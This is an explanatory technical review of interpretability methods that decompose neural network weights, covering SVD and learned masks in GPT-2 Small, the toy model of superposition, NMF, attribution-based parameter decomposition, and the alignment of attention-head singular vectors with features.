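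They interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning stores what it learns mainly in the small singular values, and speculate that compressing an aligned model could remove its alignment. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning can compensate for directions removed beforehand but not for those removed afterwards, so the two orders would give different results even if fine-tuning had changed the whole spectrum evenly. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking which singular directions the fine-tuning changed. The point about alignment remains a guess, since training a model to answer yes-or-no questions is very different from training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests.

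Small singular values may also matter at the end of a model. In 2024 Cancedda studied the 5 per cent of the unembedding matrix's input directions with the smallest singular values. According to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, removing this band at the final layer raised the loss more than removing a random subspace of the same size. The paper also cites 2025 work in which removing the smallest 5 to 15 per cent left accuracy on various tasks largely unchanged. A direction may therefore matter for predicting ordinary text without affecting the answers to a particular test.

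### Learning which directions a task needs

Removing a tenth of the spectrum shows which part of it contains the important directions but doesn't identify them individually. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) instead uses an optimiser to select the directions that a task requires in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters.

Transformer layers add learned constants, called biases, to their matrix products. To include them in the SVD, Ahmad and colleagues attach a 1 to the front of every input vector and add the bias b as an extra row of the weight matrix W. For a row vector x, multiplying [1, x] by the enlarged matrix gives xW + b. They build one such matrix for each head's QK product, one for its OV product, and one for each of the two steps of an MLP. The enlarged QK matrix still has rank 64, while the output bias raises the rank of the OV matrix to 65.

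Folding in the biases makes the SVD cover everything these linear steps do, but it requires attaching a constant whose size is arbitrary. Using 10 instead of 1, and dividing the bias row by 10, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but could alter the singular directions. Anyone who interprets a direction with a large component along the constant should check that the direction still appears when the constant is rescaled this way.

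Each singular direction then gets a mask value m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its singular value. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the optimiser adjusts only the masks to minimise

KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ × (sum of all mask values)

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the masked model assigns the same probabilities as the original and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. The second is an L1 penalty, which pushes each mask towards zero unless its direction helps the masked model match the original's predictions. The researchers set λ to 0.00015 and counted a direction as kept if its final mask exceeded 0.01.

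In the OV and MLP matrices, a mask of zero replaces a direction's real activation with its activation on a second, corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the first but calls for a different answer. For a mask of m, the researchers mix m parts of the real activation with 1 − m parts of the corrupted one. This gives the later layers realistic inputs, but it also means that a direction needs a high mask only if it carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Information that the prompts share, such as the expectation that a name comes next, is still there when the direction is masked. In the QK matrices, which get no corrupted part, a mask of zero removes the direction entirely.

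### Results on three tasks

The masks were tested on three tasks from earlier studies of GPT-2. In indirect object identification, the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that hasn't been repeated, here "Mary". In the greater-than task, it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with two digits that make a later year. In the pronoun task, it completes tag questions like "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun, here "he".

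| Task | Directions masked out (%) | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.32 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.21 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 96.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Exact match is apparently the share of prompts on which the masked and full models make the same top prediction. On pronouns, about 3 per cent of the directions give nearly the full accuracy. On indirect objects, the masked model is nine points less accurate than the full model and makes a different top prediction on almost a quarter of the prompts, so the directions it keeps leave out part of what the full model does.

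Ahmad and colleagues say that pruning had minimal impact on the greater-than task, which is hard to reconcile with an exact match of 0.33. Exact match is a strict measure here, because both 28 and 45 are correct after 1314, and the masked model may output a different valid year. They don't report how often it still outputs a later year, which would be the natural check.

They also state that the learned selection gave much lower KL divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or keeping a random selection, but they give no figures. The comparison with the largest singular values is evidence on whether size indicates importance. It is consistent with the BERT results, although a selection trained on the task should beat a rule that ignores the task. The comparison with a random selection does not settle whether the singular directions themselves are special. Testing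 that would require training masks on randomly rotated directions, a control that the GPT-2 word lists also lacked.

The strongest OV direction of head 7 in layer 11 is the clearest example of a direction that has a large singular value but that a task can do without. Its mask for the pronoun task is 0.000013, even though its singular value is 22.07 and its top tokens, "herself", "Her" and "her", suggest that it would matter. Its mean activation is 0.755 when the prompt calls for "he" and 0.774 when it calls for "she", so after multiplying by the singular value, it writes about 16.7 in one case and 17.1 in the other. The strongest OV direction of head 9 in layer 10 has a mask of 1. Its singular value is only 9.15, but its activation goes from −0.273 to 0.652, which changes what it writes by about 8.5.

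The model may still use the first direction. This direction contributes a large and nearly constant amount, which may well shift the balance between pronouns in every sentence. The corrupted prompt supplies the same amount, so the optimiser can mask the direction with little effect on the output. The masks therefore identify only the directions that distinguish the cases, not every direction the model uses.

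### Inside head 9.6

Head 6 in layer 9, or head 9.6, is one of the best-known attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues classed it in 2022 as a "name mover", a head that attends to earlier names and copies them to the output. Ahmad and colleagues examined its QK matrix and assigned separate roles to three singular directions:

| Direction, by size | Role | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Singles out the first token of the text | 0.53 |
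| 7th | Separates names from actions | 0.64 |
| 28th | Picks out names, especially at first mention | 0.97 |

The mask is highest for the direction with the smallest singular value. The role of the 7th direction is the easiest to accept, because it gives names an average score of 3.52 and verbs such as "went" and "gave" an average of −4.44. The label for the 28th direction is less certain. In the published examples, first mentions of names score between about 4 and 5.7, and "the" and "of" score 0.5 or less. But "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, more than the second mention of "Kevin" at 2.07. These scores would also fit a direction that responds partly to the position just after or between names.

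Other heads gave similar results of varying strength. In head 9.9, another name mover, the 16th direction lowers the score of a repeated name by an average of 2.31 compared with its first mention, which would help the model avoid the wrong answer. In head 10.0, the 20th direction favours the indirect object in 54 to 59 per cent of cases, which is only slightly better than chance if the alternative is the other name in the sentence.

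In the greater-than task, a direction can have a clear role and still get a mask near zero. In head 9.1, the 26th direction gives its highest score to the final digits of the starting year on 90.9 per cent of the prompts, and the 59th does so on 81.8 per cent. Yet the optimiser gave the 26th a mask of 0.00003 and the 59th a mask of 1. Several directions in this head point to the same token, and a penalty on the number of directions encourages the optimiser to drop redundant ones. The 26th may still contribute in the full model.

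In their abstract, Ahmad and colleagues call such computations within one head "superposed", meaning that the head performs several functions along perpendicular directions. A head whose QK matrix has rank 64 has room for 64 such functions without interference. Three roles in head 9.6 are therefore not evidence of superposition in the usual sense of representing more features than there are dimensions.

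### Swapping "he" and "she"

The masks show that certain directions are enough to reproduce the model's predictions on the pronoun task. To test whether these directions can also change the model's answer, the researchers replaced the activation of each pronoun direction with its average for the opposite gender. In some runs they also multiplied the singular values by a fixed factor. They added the resulting change to the residual stream just before the final step, so the test measures only the directions' immediate effect on the token scores, not their effects through later layers.

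| Directions swapped | Multiplier | "he" turned into "she" (%) | "she" turned into "he" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pronoun directions | 1 | 83.5 | 4.7 |
| All pronoun directions | 2 | 100 | 67.0 |
| All pronoun directions | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Only those of the prompt's own gender | 1 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| Only those of the prompt's own gender | 5 | 100 | 99.1 |

The researchers write that such interventions flip the pronoun with perfect accuracy, but this holds in both directions only when they amplify the change. With a multiplier of 20, the correct pronoun goes from leading by about 2.5 to trailing by about 42 on masculine prompts, far outside anything the model does by itself. The amplified results are also close to guaranteed, because the researchers chose output directions that point towards pronouns in the vocabulary. Adding enough of a vector that points towards "she" will produce "she"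 whether or not the model relies on that vector.

The rows without amplification are more informative. In these, moving the activations to ordinary values for the other gender usually changes "he" to "she". In the opposite direction, it narrows the lead of "she" from 2.84 to 1.01 but seldom reverses it, so other parts of the model must also favour "she" on those prompts. None of the four experiments swaps directions unrelated to gender, so they don't show how much of the effect is specific to the selected directions.

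### Fixed axes

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small model on standard tasks, and that their masks don't establish each direction's causal role in the whole model. They also factor every matrix separately, which can hide behaviour that arises from interactions between heads and layers. This may matter a lot, since the directions in the pronoun task come from several heads and swapping only some of them rarely changed the answer.

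Every result obtained with masks is also limited because the optimiser can scale each singular direction up or down but can't rotate it. If a function lies halfway between two singular directions, the optimiser has to keep both, and it will keep the same two for any other function in the plane they span. For example, when the two input features of the small matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) never occur together, a mask has to keep both of its singular directions. A sparse mask therefore shows that a task needs only a small part of the space, but the functions inside that part may not align with the singular directions. The researchers suggest letting the directions shift slightly during optimisation. That would help with functions perpendicular to one another, but not with features in superposition.

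## Five features in two dimensions: why there are too few factors

Nobody has a list of GPT-2's true features, so it is hard to tell how much superposition limits SVD there. Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough that the true features are known. Braun and colleagues used one of these networks to argue that neither SVD nor NMF can recover its mechanisms "even in principle". They are right about SVD. NMF is not bound by the same limit, but it falls short for a different reason.

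### The toy model of superposition

The network receives the strengths of five features, squeezes them into two numbers, and tries to reproduce the original five:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of five strengths, W has two rows and five columns, and b holds a bias for each output. Multiplying x by W gives a hidden vector with two entries, and multiplying that by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, gives five numbers again. If only feature 3 is active, with strength one, the hidden vector is the third column of W. Each column of W is therefore one feature's direction in the hidden space.

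What the network learns depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues gave the five features unequal importance. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

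In a regular pentagon with columns of length one, the weights are:

```
W = | 1  0.31  -0.81  -0.81   0.31 |
    | 0  0.95   0.59  -0.59  -0.95 |
```

Neighbouring columns are 72 degrees apart, and other pairs are 144 degrees apart. If only feature 3 is active, with strength one, WᵀWx is (−0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81). The two values of 0.31 are interference from the neighbours. A bias of −0.31 on every output cancels them, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving (0, 0, 0.69, 0, 0). Slightly longer columns would restore feature 3 to full strength.

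The ReLU is essential for recovering the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, with two features stored in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

The scheme also relies on features rarely being active together. Columns 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times column 2. If features 1 and 3 are both active with strength one, the hidden vector is the same as for feature 2 alone at strength 0.62, so the output shows feature 2 and not features 1 and 3. In Braun and colleagues' version of the model, each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the rest. So only about 2 per cent of inputs have two or more active features, and 90 per cent of inputs with any active feature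 have exactly one.

### Five mechanisms that add up to W

Braun and colleagues propose one mechanism for each feature, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which presents a later method, takes the same five as the correct answer. Mechanism c is column c of W times a row vector with a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. For feature 3 this gives:

```
Z3 = | 0  0  -0.81  0  0 |
     | 0  0   0.59  0  0 |
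```

Each mechanism is a rank-one matrix that holds one column of W and is zero everywhere else, so the five add up to W exactly. On an input with only feature 3, replacing W with Z₃ in both places gives (0, 0, 0.69, 0, 0), the same output as the whole network. The other four columns contribute only interference, which the bias and the ReLU remove, so shrinking or deleting them in any combination does not change the output. In a trained network the match is close but not exact. Strictly, each mechanism should also include its own entry of the bias, but Braun and colleagues do not split the biases.

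### What SVD returns instead

The output directions and singular values of W come from WWᵀ:

```
WWᵀ = | 2.5   0  |
      |  0   2.5 |
```

This matrix stretches every direction equally, so both singular values are √2.5, or about 1.58. As with any tie, the singular directions are arbitrary, and any two perpendicular directions in the hidden plane will do. If we choose the coordinate axes, the input directions are the rows of W divided by 1.58:

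v₁ = (0.63, 0.20, −0.51, −0.51, 0.20)

v₂ = (0, 0.60, 0.37, −0.37, −0.60)

v₁ mixes all five features and v₂ mixes four. Choosing other axes changes the mixture but can't isolate a single feature. Only 40 per cent of the squared length of each feature's input vector lies in the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂, so no valid SVD has an input direction with a cosine similarity above 0.63 to any feature. In general, the average share across features is the rank divided by the number of features. With 40 features in ten dimensions, it is 25 per cent, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.5.

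Running the network with only part of W shows what the mixing does. On an input with feature 3 alone at strength one, the outputs are:

| Part of W kept | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of W | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Mechanism Z₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| First singular term | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Second singular term | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

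Features 3 and 4 are indistinguishable with the first term alone, and the output mostly shows feature 2 with the second alone. A better choice of axes would not help much, because no two directions in the pentagon are opposite or perpendicular. At most one of the five features can therefore lie along a singular axis, and the other four always require both terms.

The tie is not the root of the problem. Doubling column 1, as if the network represented feature 1 more strongly, breaks it:

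```
WWᵀ = | 5.5   0  |
      |  0   2.5 |
```

The singular values are now about 2.35 and 1.58, and the directions are fixed apart from their signs. The top output direction is (1, 0), the direction of feature 1, but the corresponding input direction is (0.85, 0.13, −0.34, −0.34, 0.13), which still mixes all five features.

Labelling this term by its output, as Millidge and Black labelled directions in GPT-2, would make it the feature 1 direction. But it also writes −0.81 along that direction when feature 3 or 4 is active, and 0.31 when feature 2 or 5 is. Deleting the term changes the hidden vector whichever feature is active, while deleting the true mechanism for feature 1 changes it only when feature 1 is active. The second term's output direction doesn't match any feature, and the nearest is 18 degrees away.

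The mixing shrinks as feature 1 gets stronger. The cosine between the top input direction and feature 1 is 0.85 when the column has length two, 0.97 at length five and 0.99 at length ten. SVD can therefore nearly isolate a feature that is much stronger than the ones it overlaps with.

### The rank argument

The singular terms of a matrix are perpendicular and cannot outnumber its rank. SVD therefore cannot give every mechanism its own term if a network has more mechanisms than the rank of its weight matrix. The pentagon shows that this can happen, with five mechanisms and a rank of two, but for large language models it remains a hypothesis. The limit is tightest in attention heads. In GPT-2 medium, a head's OV matrix has a rank of at most 64, so a head with 65 distinct mechanisms would exceed it.

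SVD can reveal more features than terms, because each singular direction has two ends. In the network that stores four features as two pairs of opposites, SVD returns one term for each pair, with one feature at each end, if the pairs differ in strength. GPT-2's direction with fire at one end and ice at the other may be an example. But this works only if the pairs are perpendicular, and it doesn't work for the pentagon because none of its features are opposites.

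SVD can also fail when there are only a few mechanisms. It did not recover the two mechanisms of the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) because the matrix's columns, (3, 4) and (0, 5), are not perpendicular.

The last premise is that features usually occur one at a time. This makes the five columns the right mechanisms, but W doesn't contain that information about the inputs. If the network received only multiples of v₁ or v₂, each input would need one singular term but four or five columns, and the singular terms would be the better division. As with the smaller matrix, no factorisation of the weights alone, including NMF, can determine which case applies.

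### Is NMF limited by the rank too?

Braun and colleagues state that NMF, like SVD, can find at most as many components as the rank of W. We can test this first on matrices with no negative entries. The non-negative rank of such a matrix is the smallest number of NMF factors that reproduce it exactly. In *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Gillis (2017) notes that this number is at least the ordinary rank and at most the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns. A non-negative matrix with two rows and five columns therefore needs at most two factors.

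For other shapes, the non-negative rank can exceed the rank. One example is:

```
| 1  1  0  0 |
| 0  1  1  0 |
| 0  0  1  1 |
| 1  0  0  1 |
```

The first and third rows have the same sum as the second and fourth, so the fourth row is a combination of the other three and the rank is three. SVD would return three terms, but NMF needs four. If one factor contributed to the first two 1s on the diagonal, it would also put a positive number in row 2, column 1, because a factor is a column times a row. The matrix has a zero there, and no other factor can cancel the positive number because NMF allows no negative entries. The same reasoning rules out every other pair, so each of the four diagonal entries needs its own factor.

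The gap between rank and non-negative rank can be larger. Gillis describes a family of six-by-six matrices, all of rank three, whose non-negative rank goes from three to four to five as a single parameter in their entries changes. The number of factors therefore depends on how the columns are arranged within the non-negative region as well as on the rank, and it isn't a count of mechanisms.

A researcher can also use more factors than the non-negative rank, which is only the smallest number that gives an exact factorisation. Any matrix equals itself times the identity matrix, which gives one factor for each column. One-sided NMF allows this even though the pentagon's weights include negative entries, because it requires only one side to be non-negative, and the identity matrix is. The five factors this gives for W are exactly the five mechanisms, so NMF can in principle divide W correctly,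 contrary to what Braun and colleagues say.

Nothing in NMF favours this solution. One-sided NMF needs only three factors to reproduce the pentagon exactly. Two are too few because adding positive multiples of two vectors reaches less than half of the plane, while the columns of W point all the way round. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) proves that the best one-sided factorisation with r factors is at least as accurate as an SVD cut off after r − 1 terms. Two SVD terms reproduce W exactly, so three NMF factors do too. Any three directions that surround the origin work, so there are infinitely many solutions.

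The freedom remains even with five factors. Column 2 is 1.62 times the sum of columns 1 and 3, so the factors for features 1 and 3 can also produce column 2 together, leaving the fifth factor empty. This factorisation reproduces W exactly, as the true mechanisms do.

Even the matrix above, which needs all four of its factors, has more than one exact factorisation. In *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016) reorder its rows and columns, add a row of zeros, and show that either its rows or its columns can serve as the factors. They also point out that researchers typically assume that the non-negative rank equals the rank, which excludes one source of ambiguity. This assumption also excludes the matrices for which NMF needs more factors than SVD. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025)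 reports that the known classes of matrices with a unique exact factorisation are not stable under perturbations. Trained weights are unlikely to fall exactly into such a class.

A preference for sparse factors would pick out the five features in the pentagon. The identity matrix has only five non-zero entries, and every other exact solution has more, except those that just reorder or rescale its factors. But the same preference would split nearly any matrix into its columns, regardless of what the network does with it. The columns are correct in the toy model because each input coordinate is one feature. The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary, so there is no such reason to trust the columns of a matrix that reads from it.

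In practice, researchers have not tried surplus factors on weights. The Circuits team chose two factors for the high-low frequency detectors and three for its coloured pictures, to get a short description. With so few factors, NMF must merge mechanisms if there are many, whatever its theoretical limit.

### Averages and larger dictionaries

When a reader pointed out the rank limit, Millidge and Black agreed that SVD can't recover all the directions in superposition. But they said nobody knows how fully a network uses its capacity for extra directions, so SVD might still find a reasonable fraction of the relevant ones. They also suggested that if a network places related features close together, a singular direction might be a useful average of them.

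A small example supports the second point. Suppose two features have columns of length one that point 20 degrees apart. The top singular direction has a singular value of 1.39 and responds to both features equally, so it represents what they have in common. The other has a singular value of only 0.25 and represents the difference between them. If GPT-2 stores words for lawsuits and prisons this way, we should expect SVD to produce a themed list for "law".

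Averaging the two features leaves the difference between them in the weak direction, so someone who examines only the largest singular values will miss it. This may be one reason small singular values matter, as they do in BERT. The reply also depends on related features being close together. In the pentagon the features are spread evenly, and a singular direction with weights such as 0.63, 0.20 and −0.51 is not an average of any group of features.

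The same reader proposed sparse coding, which looks for a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, such that each sample is a combination of only a few. Millidge and Black said they were already working on this. Sparse coding suits the toy model well if the samples are hidden vectors. Nine in ten of the non-zero hidden vectors contain exactly one feature, so they lie along five rays from the origin, and a dictionary of five directions describes them best. For the general case, Shi and colleagues cite results showing that a single linear map needs a layer width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination, while sparse optimisation can recover the features with a width roughly linear in that number.

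However, sparse coding of hidden vectors uses data, so it is no longer a factorisation of weights, and it describes what the network represents rather than what the weights do. Braun and colleagues object that nothing limits the size of the dictionary. Even if a layer applies one simple linear map to all its inputs, a sparse dictionary can still describe it in ever finer detail by adding directions for more specific inputs. The number of parameter components can't grow like this, because the components have to add up to the weights.

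### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues propose attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which starts with a set of candidate components P₁, P₂ and so on, each with the same shape as the network's weights. An optimiser adjusts them all to reduce a weighted sum of three losses.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. By itself, it allows any exact decomposition of the weights, including SVD.

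The minimality loss trains the components so that a few are enough for each input. APD first uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output. For each output, it multiplies the gradient with respect to each weight by that weight's value in the component, then adds up the products. The component's attribution is the root mean square of these sums over all the outputs. When only feature 3 is active in the pentagon, at a strength below one, the ReLU sets the other four outputs to zero, and output 3 depends only on column 3. Mechanism Z₃ therefore has a positive attribution and the other mechanisms have zero attribution, whereas both singular terms have positive attributions. APD then runs the network with only the components with the largest attributions and penalises any difference from the original output.

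The simplicity loss keeps the active components low in rank. Rank changes in whole steps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. APD instead minimises the sum of each component's singular values raised to a power p, which is usually just below one. In the pentagon, with p = 1, this sum is 1 for a true mechanism and 3.16 for the undivided matrix W. APD thus uses singular values to keep each component simple, not to decide where to divide the weights.

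The last two losses approximate a description length in bits. For each active component, the description must give its index among the C components, which takes log₂C bits, and α bits for each rank, where α is the precision of the numbers. On an input with one active feature, the lengths are:

| Division of W | Active components | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Five mechanisms | 1 of 5 | α + 2.3 |
| Two singular terms | 2 of 2 | 2α + 2 |
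| W undivided | 1 of 1 | 2α |

The mechanisms give the shortest description whenever α is above 2.3 bits. For four features in two pairs of opposites, SVD gives a shorter description by the same formula. One singular term covers both members of a pair, so SVD needs α + 1 bits, compared with α + 2 for four separate mechanisms. By this standard, one part per feature is not always the best division. APD's practical penalty would still tend to separate such a pair if the two features seldom occur together, because a term that covers both has a larger singular value.

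Using few components at a time does not guarantee that they are real. Braun and colleagues describe a way to cheat, in which most of the components are unrelated expert networks, each good at one task, and a last component equals the original weights minus all the others. The components sum exactly to the original weights, and one is enough for each task, but they have nothing to do with how the original network works. Braun and colleagues therefore define a component as inactive only if removing it, partly or completely and in any combination with other inactive components, does not change the output. Testing every combination would take too much computation, so APD relies on attributions. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) still lists removal in any combination among the requirements for such a decomposition.

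### What APD found in the toy model

Braun and colleagues ran APD on the model with five features in two dimensions and on a larger one with 40 features in ten dimensions. In the larger model they supplied 50 components and allowed ten to fall out of use. They then matched each column of W to the component whose corresponding column pointed in the most similar direction, and averaged the cosine similarities and the ratios of the lengths:

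| Model | Cosine similarity | Length relative to W |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

For comparison, the two singular terms of the ideal pentagon would score about 0.90 on both measures, because in two dimensions every column lies within 45° of one of two perpendicular axes. The larger model is a harder test. If its columns point in random directions relative to the singular axes, a typical column's best match would have a cosine of only about 0.6, so SVD could not come close to APD's 0.996.

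Neither measure shows whether the components are separate, because a single component equal to all of W would score a perfect 1 on both. The evidence for separation is the team's plots of the individual components in the smaller model, where each component closely matches one column of W.

The columns are too short because the separation is incomplete. The components add up to W, so the missing 11 per cent of a typical column in the smaller model must be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that the minimality and simplicity losses conflict. Interference adds noise to the original network's output, and the components learn small amounts of one another's columns to reproduce that noise.

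Reading off the columns of W would have given a perfect answer without any training, so the task is difficult only if a method doesn't know that the columns are special. APD succeeds without using that information. Its three losses don't depend on the original input coordinates, and would keep the same values if we rotated those coordinates and adjusted the matrix that reads the inputs to match. One-sided NMF with a preference for sparse factors would no longer find the mechanisms after the same change.

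Training was fragile. In the smaller model, APD worked only when the researchers calculated attributions from the sum of the components instead of the original network. This change did not help in their other experiments. They blame the heavy interference between five features in such a small space, and had less trouble with larger toy models. Many of their experiments also needed extensive tuning to find the correct solution. Since each component can be as large as the network itself, memory use could, in the worst case, grow with the square of the number of weights. They considered this version of APD suitable only for toy models.

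## When singular vectors match features in attention heads

The rank argument applies to matrices that must represent every feature, like W in the pentagon. The QK matrix of an attention head only has to respond to the features that determine where the head attends. There may be few enough of these to fit within its rank, even if the residual stream holds far more features than it has dimensions. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (ICML 2026), Franco, Loughridge and Crovella argue that training then aligns the head's singular vectors with those features. Their paper is the strongest reply so far to the view that superposition rules out SVD.

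The pentagon shows how this is possible. Suppose a head should attend whenever the receiving token contains feature 1 and the source token contains feature 3. If w₁ and w₃ are the directions of these features, the QK matrix w₁w₃ᵀ gives such a pair a score of 1. The matrix has rank one, so SVD returns w₁ and w₃ exactly, even though five features share two dimensions. Superposition still causes the head to make mistakes. If the receiving token contains feature 3 and the source token contains feature 1, each has a component of −0.81 along the direction it is compared with, and the score is (−0.81) × (−0.81), or about 0.65.

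### A toy model with an attention head

We chose the QK matrix in this example by hand. To find out what QK matrix training produces, Franco and colleagues extended Elhage and colleagues' toy model, an autoencoder that compresses feature strengths into a shorter vector and then reconstructs them. In the extended model, the short vectors serve as tokens, and an attention head scores one token against several others and turns the scores into shares.

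The researchers choose which pairs of features should attract attention and give each pair a target number for how strongly. The head's score should equal this number multiplied by the strength of the first feature in the receiving token and the strength of the second in the source token. Training reduces the reconstruction error and the attention error together, so it adjusts the features' directions and the head's weights at the same time. The researchers can see both, which is never the case in a language model.

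The first run had 20 features in ten dimensions. Without the attention head, the features formed ten pairs of opposites, one pair per dimension. The researchers then added a head that should attend when one particular feature was in the receiving token and another was in the source token. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector matched the receiving token's feature, and the right singular vector matched the source token's feature. These two features had also become perpendicular to the other 18.

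A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to recognise, with targets falling from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last. All 40 features in these pairs matched singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets.

In a run with four pairs, the matches formed one after another. The top left singular vector settled at around step 1,500, on a feature that hardly moved during training. The second kept turning until about step 4,000, and then its feature also turned abruptly. So both the singular vectors and the features can move as matches form.

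Singular vectors still matched features when the ten dimensions held 10 to 30 features, when heads had 4 to 10 dimensions, and when the weight of the attention error varied over a hundredfold range. They also matched when features appeared in anywhere from 100 to 3.8 per cent of tokens. Below that, each pair appeared too rarely for the head to learn it. This lower limit matters because superposition is strongest for rare features. Many features of real text are surely much rarer, though language models are also trained on far more examples.

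### What the theorem proves

Franco and colleagues also prove that a match should occur when a head has to recognise one pair of features, a in the receiving token and b in the source token. Let the columns of a matrix A be all the features that can occur in receiving tokens, and let the columns of B be those that can occur in source tokens. Ideally, the head would give a score of 1 to the pair a and b and 0 to every other combination. The table of scores AᵀW_QK B would then have a single non-zero entry. Multiplying it by A on the left and Bᵀ on the right gives

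(AAᵀ) W_QK (BBᵀ) = abᵀ

and solving for the head's matrix gives

W_QK = [(AAᵀ)⁻¹a] [(BBᵀ)⁻¹b]ᵀ

The right-hand side is a column times a row, so the matrix has rank one. Its singular vectors are (AAᵀ)⁻¹a and (BBᵀ)⁻¹b, scaled to length one. AAᵀ acts as the covariance of the features and measures how far they together extend in each direction. Multiplying a feature by the inverse, (AAᵀ)⁻¹, is called whitening.

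For example, if feature a is (1, 0) and another feature, 60 degrees away, is (0.5, 0.87), whitening turns a into (1, −0.58). This vector is perpendicular to the other feature and 30 degrees from a. The singular vector therefore detects a without responding to the other feature, but its direction differs from a's. Multiplying it by AAᵀ gives a back.

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and whitening changes only a feature's length. The singular vectors then match the features exactly. The pentagon and the ten pairs of opposites both meet this condition.

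The rest of the proof shows that training has no other optimum. The attention error is lowest only if the head's shares equal the target shares for every possible set of tokens. Two sets of scores produce the same shares only if they differ by a constant. Since the tokens vary in every direction, only one QK matrix produces the target shares for every set.

With more features than dimensions, usually no matrix can follow the ideal rule of giving 1 to one pair and 0 to all the others, as the false match in the pentagon shows. The matrix above comes closest in the least-squares sense, and the formal theorem makes it the head's target in place of the ideal rule. This target already has rank one, so the theorem adds only that training must recover it. The toy runs are better evidence that a head ends up with such a matrix, because in those the researchers trained the head on the ideal rule.

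### Why the head's features become perpendicular to the rest

Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, so SVD can match several features at once only if they are nearly perpendicular too. Franco and colleagues attribute the features' perpendicular arrangement to the reconstruction error, which grows when features interfere. They prove a version of this for two pairs of features, assuming that the first pair already matches the top singular vectors, the head's weights stay fixed, and the loss penalises overlap between the two source features. Under these assumptions, if the head can do its task equally well with perpendicular features, the best solution has perpendicular features.

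This follows almost directly from the penalty, but it doesn't explain why the features the head uses are the ones that get their own dimensions. Without a head, the autoencoder represented features in pairs of opposites. The attention scores may explain the difference. If features 1 and 2 each have an opposite, the head's score for the two opposites is (−1) × (−1), the same as for the correct pair, so the head would attend just as strongly to the wrong tokens. Giving both features their own dimensions removes this error and makes the ideal scores possible.

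This process takes the head's features out of superposition but increases superposition among the others. If the head's 40 features in the larger run are all perpendicular to one another, the remaining 60 have to share ten dimensions, with six features per dimension instead of two.

### Unevenly spread features

Features in real models are spread unevenly. Franco and colleagues estimated how unevenly in GPT-2 Small, using the 24,576 directions of a sparse autoencoder as stand-ins for features. Their measure of unevenness, which is zero for a perfectly even spread, ranged from about 10 to 55 across the layers. A value of 10 means the features have 11 times as much squared length along the most crowded direction as along an average one.

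A second theorem limits the angle between features and singular vectors when the spread is slightly uneven, but its bound is too weak to help here. If both sets of features are equally uneven, the bound no longer excludes any angle once the measure exceeds about 0.11, and GPT-2's lowest value is about ninety times that.

To test uneven features, the researchers fixed 20 features in ten dimensions, stretched them all along one random direction, and trained only the head, on four pairs. The mean cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75, even when the features were nearly as uneven as the worst layer of GPT-2.

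This is less impressive than it sounds, because each feature could match any of ten singular vectors, and a random direction in ten dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.6 with the closest one by chance. A cosine of 0.75 also leaves over 40 per cent of a feature's squared length unexplained. The test began from a favourable arrangement too, since the features that the head used were perpendicular before the stretch. Multiplying the singular vectors by the features' covariance improved the match considerably, as the first theorem implies. In a language model, however, this requires an estimate of the features, which are what the researcher is trying to find.

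Many language models rotate each token's query and key vectors by angles that depend on its position, so the effective QK matrix changes with the distance between two tokens. The team added this rotation to the toy model and factored the matrix for distance zero. The singular vectors still matched the features, including a pair whose target depended on distance.

### Sparse attention decomposition

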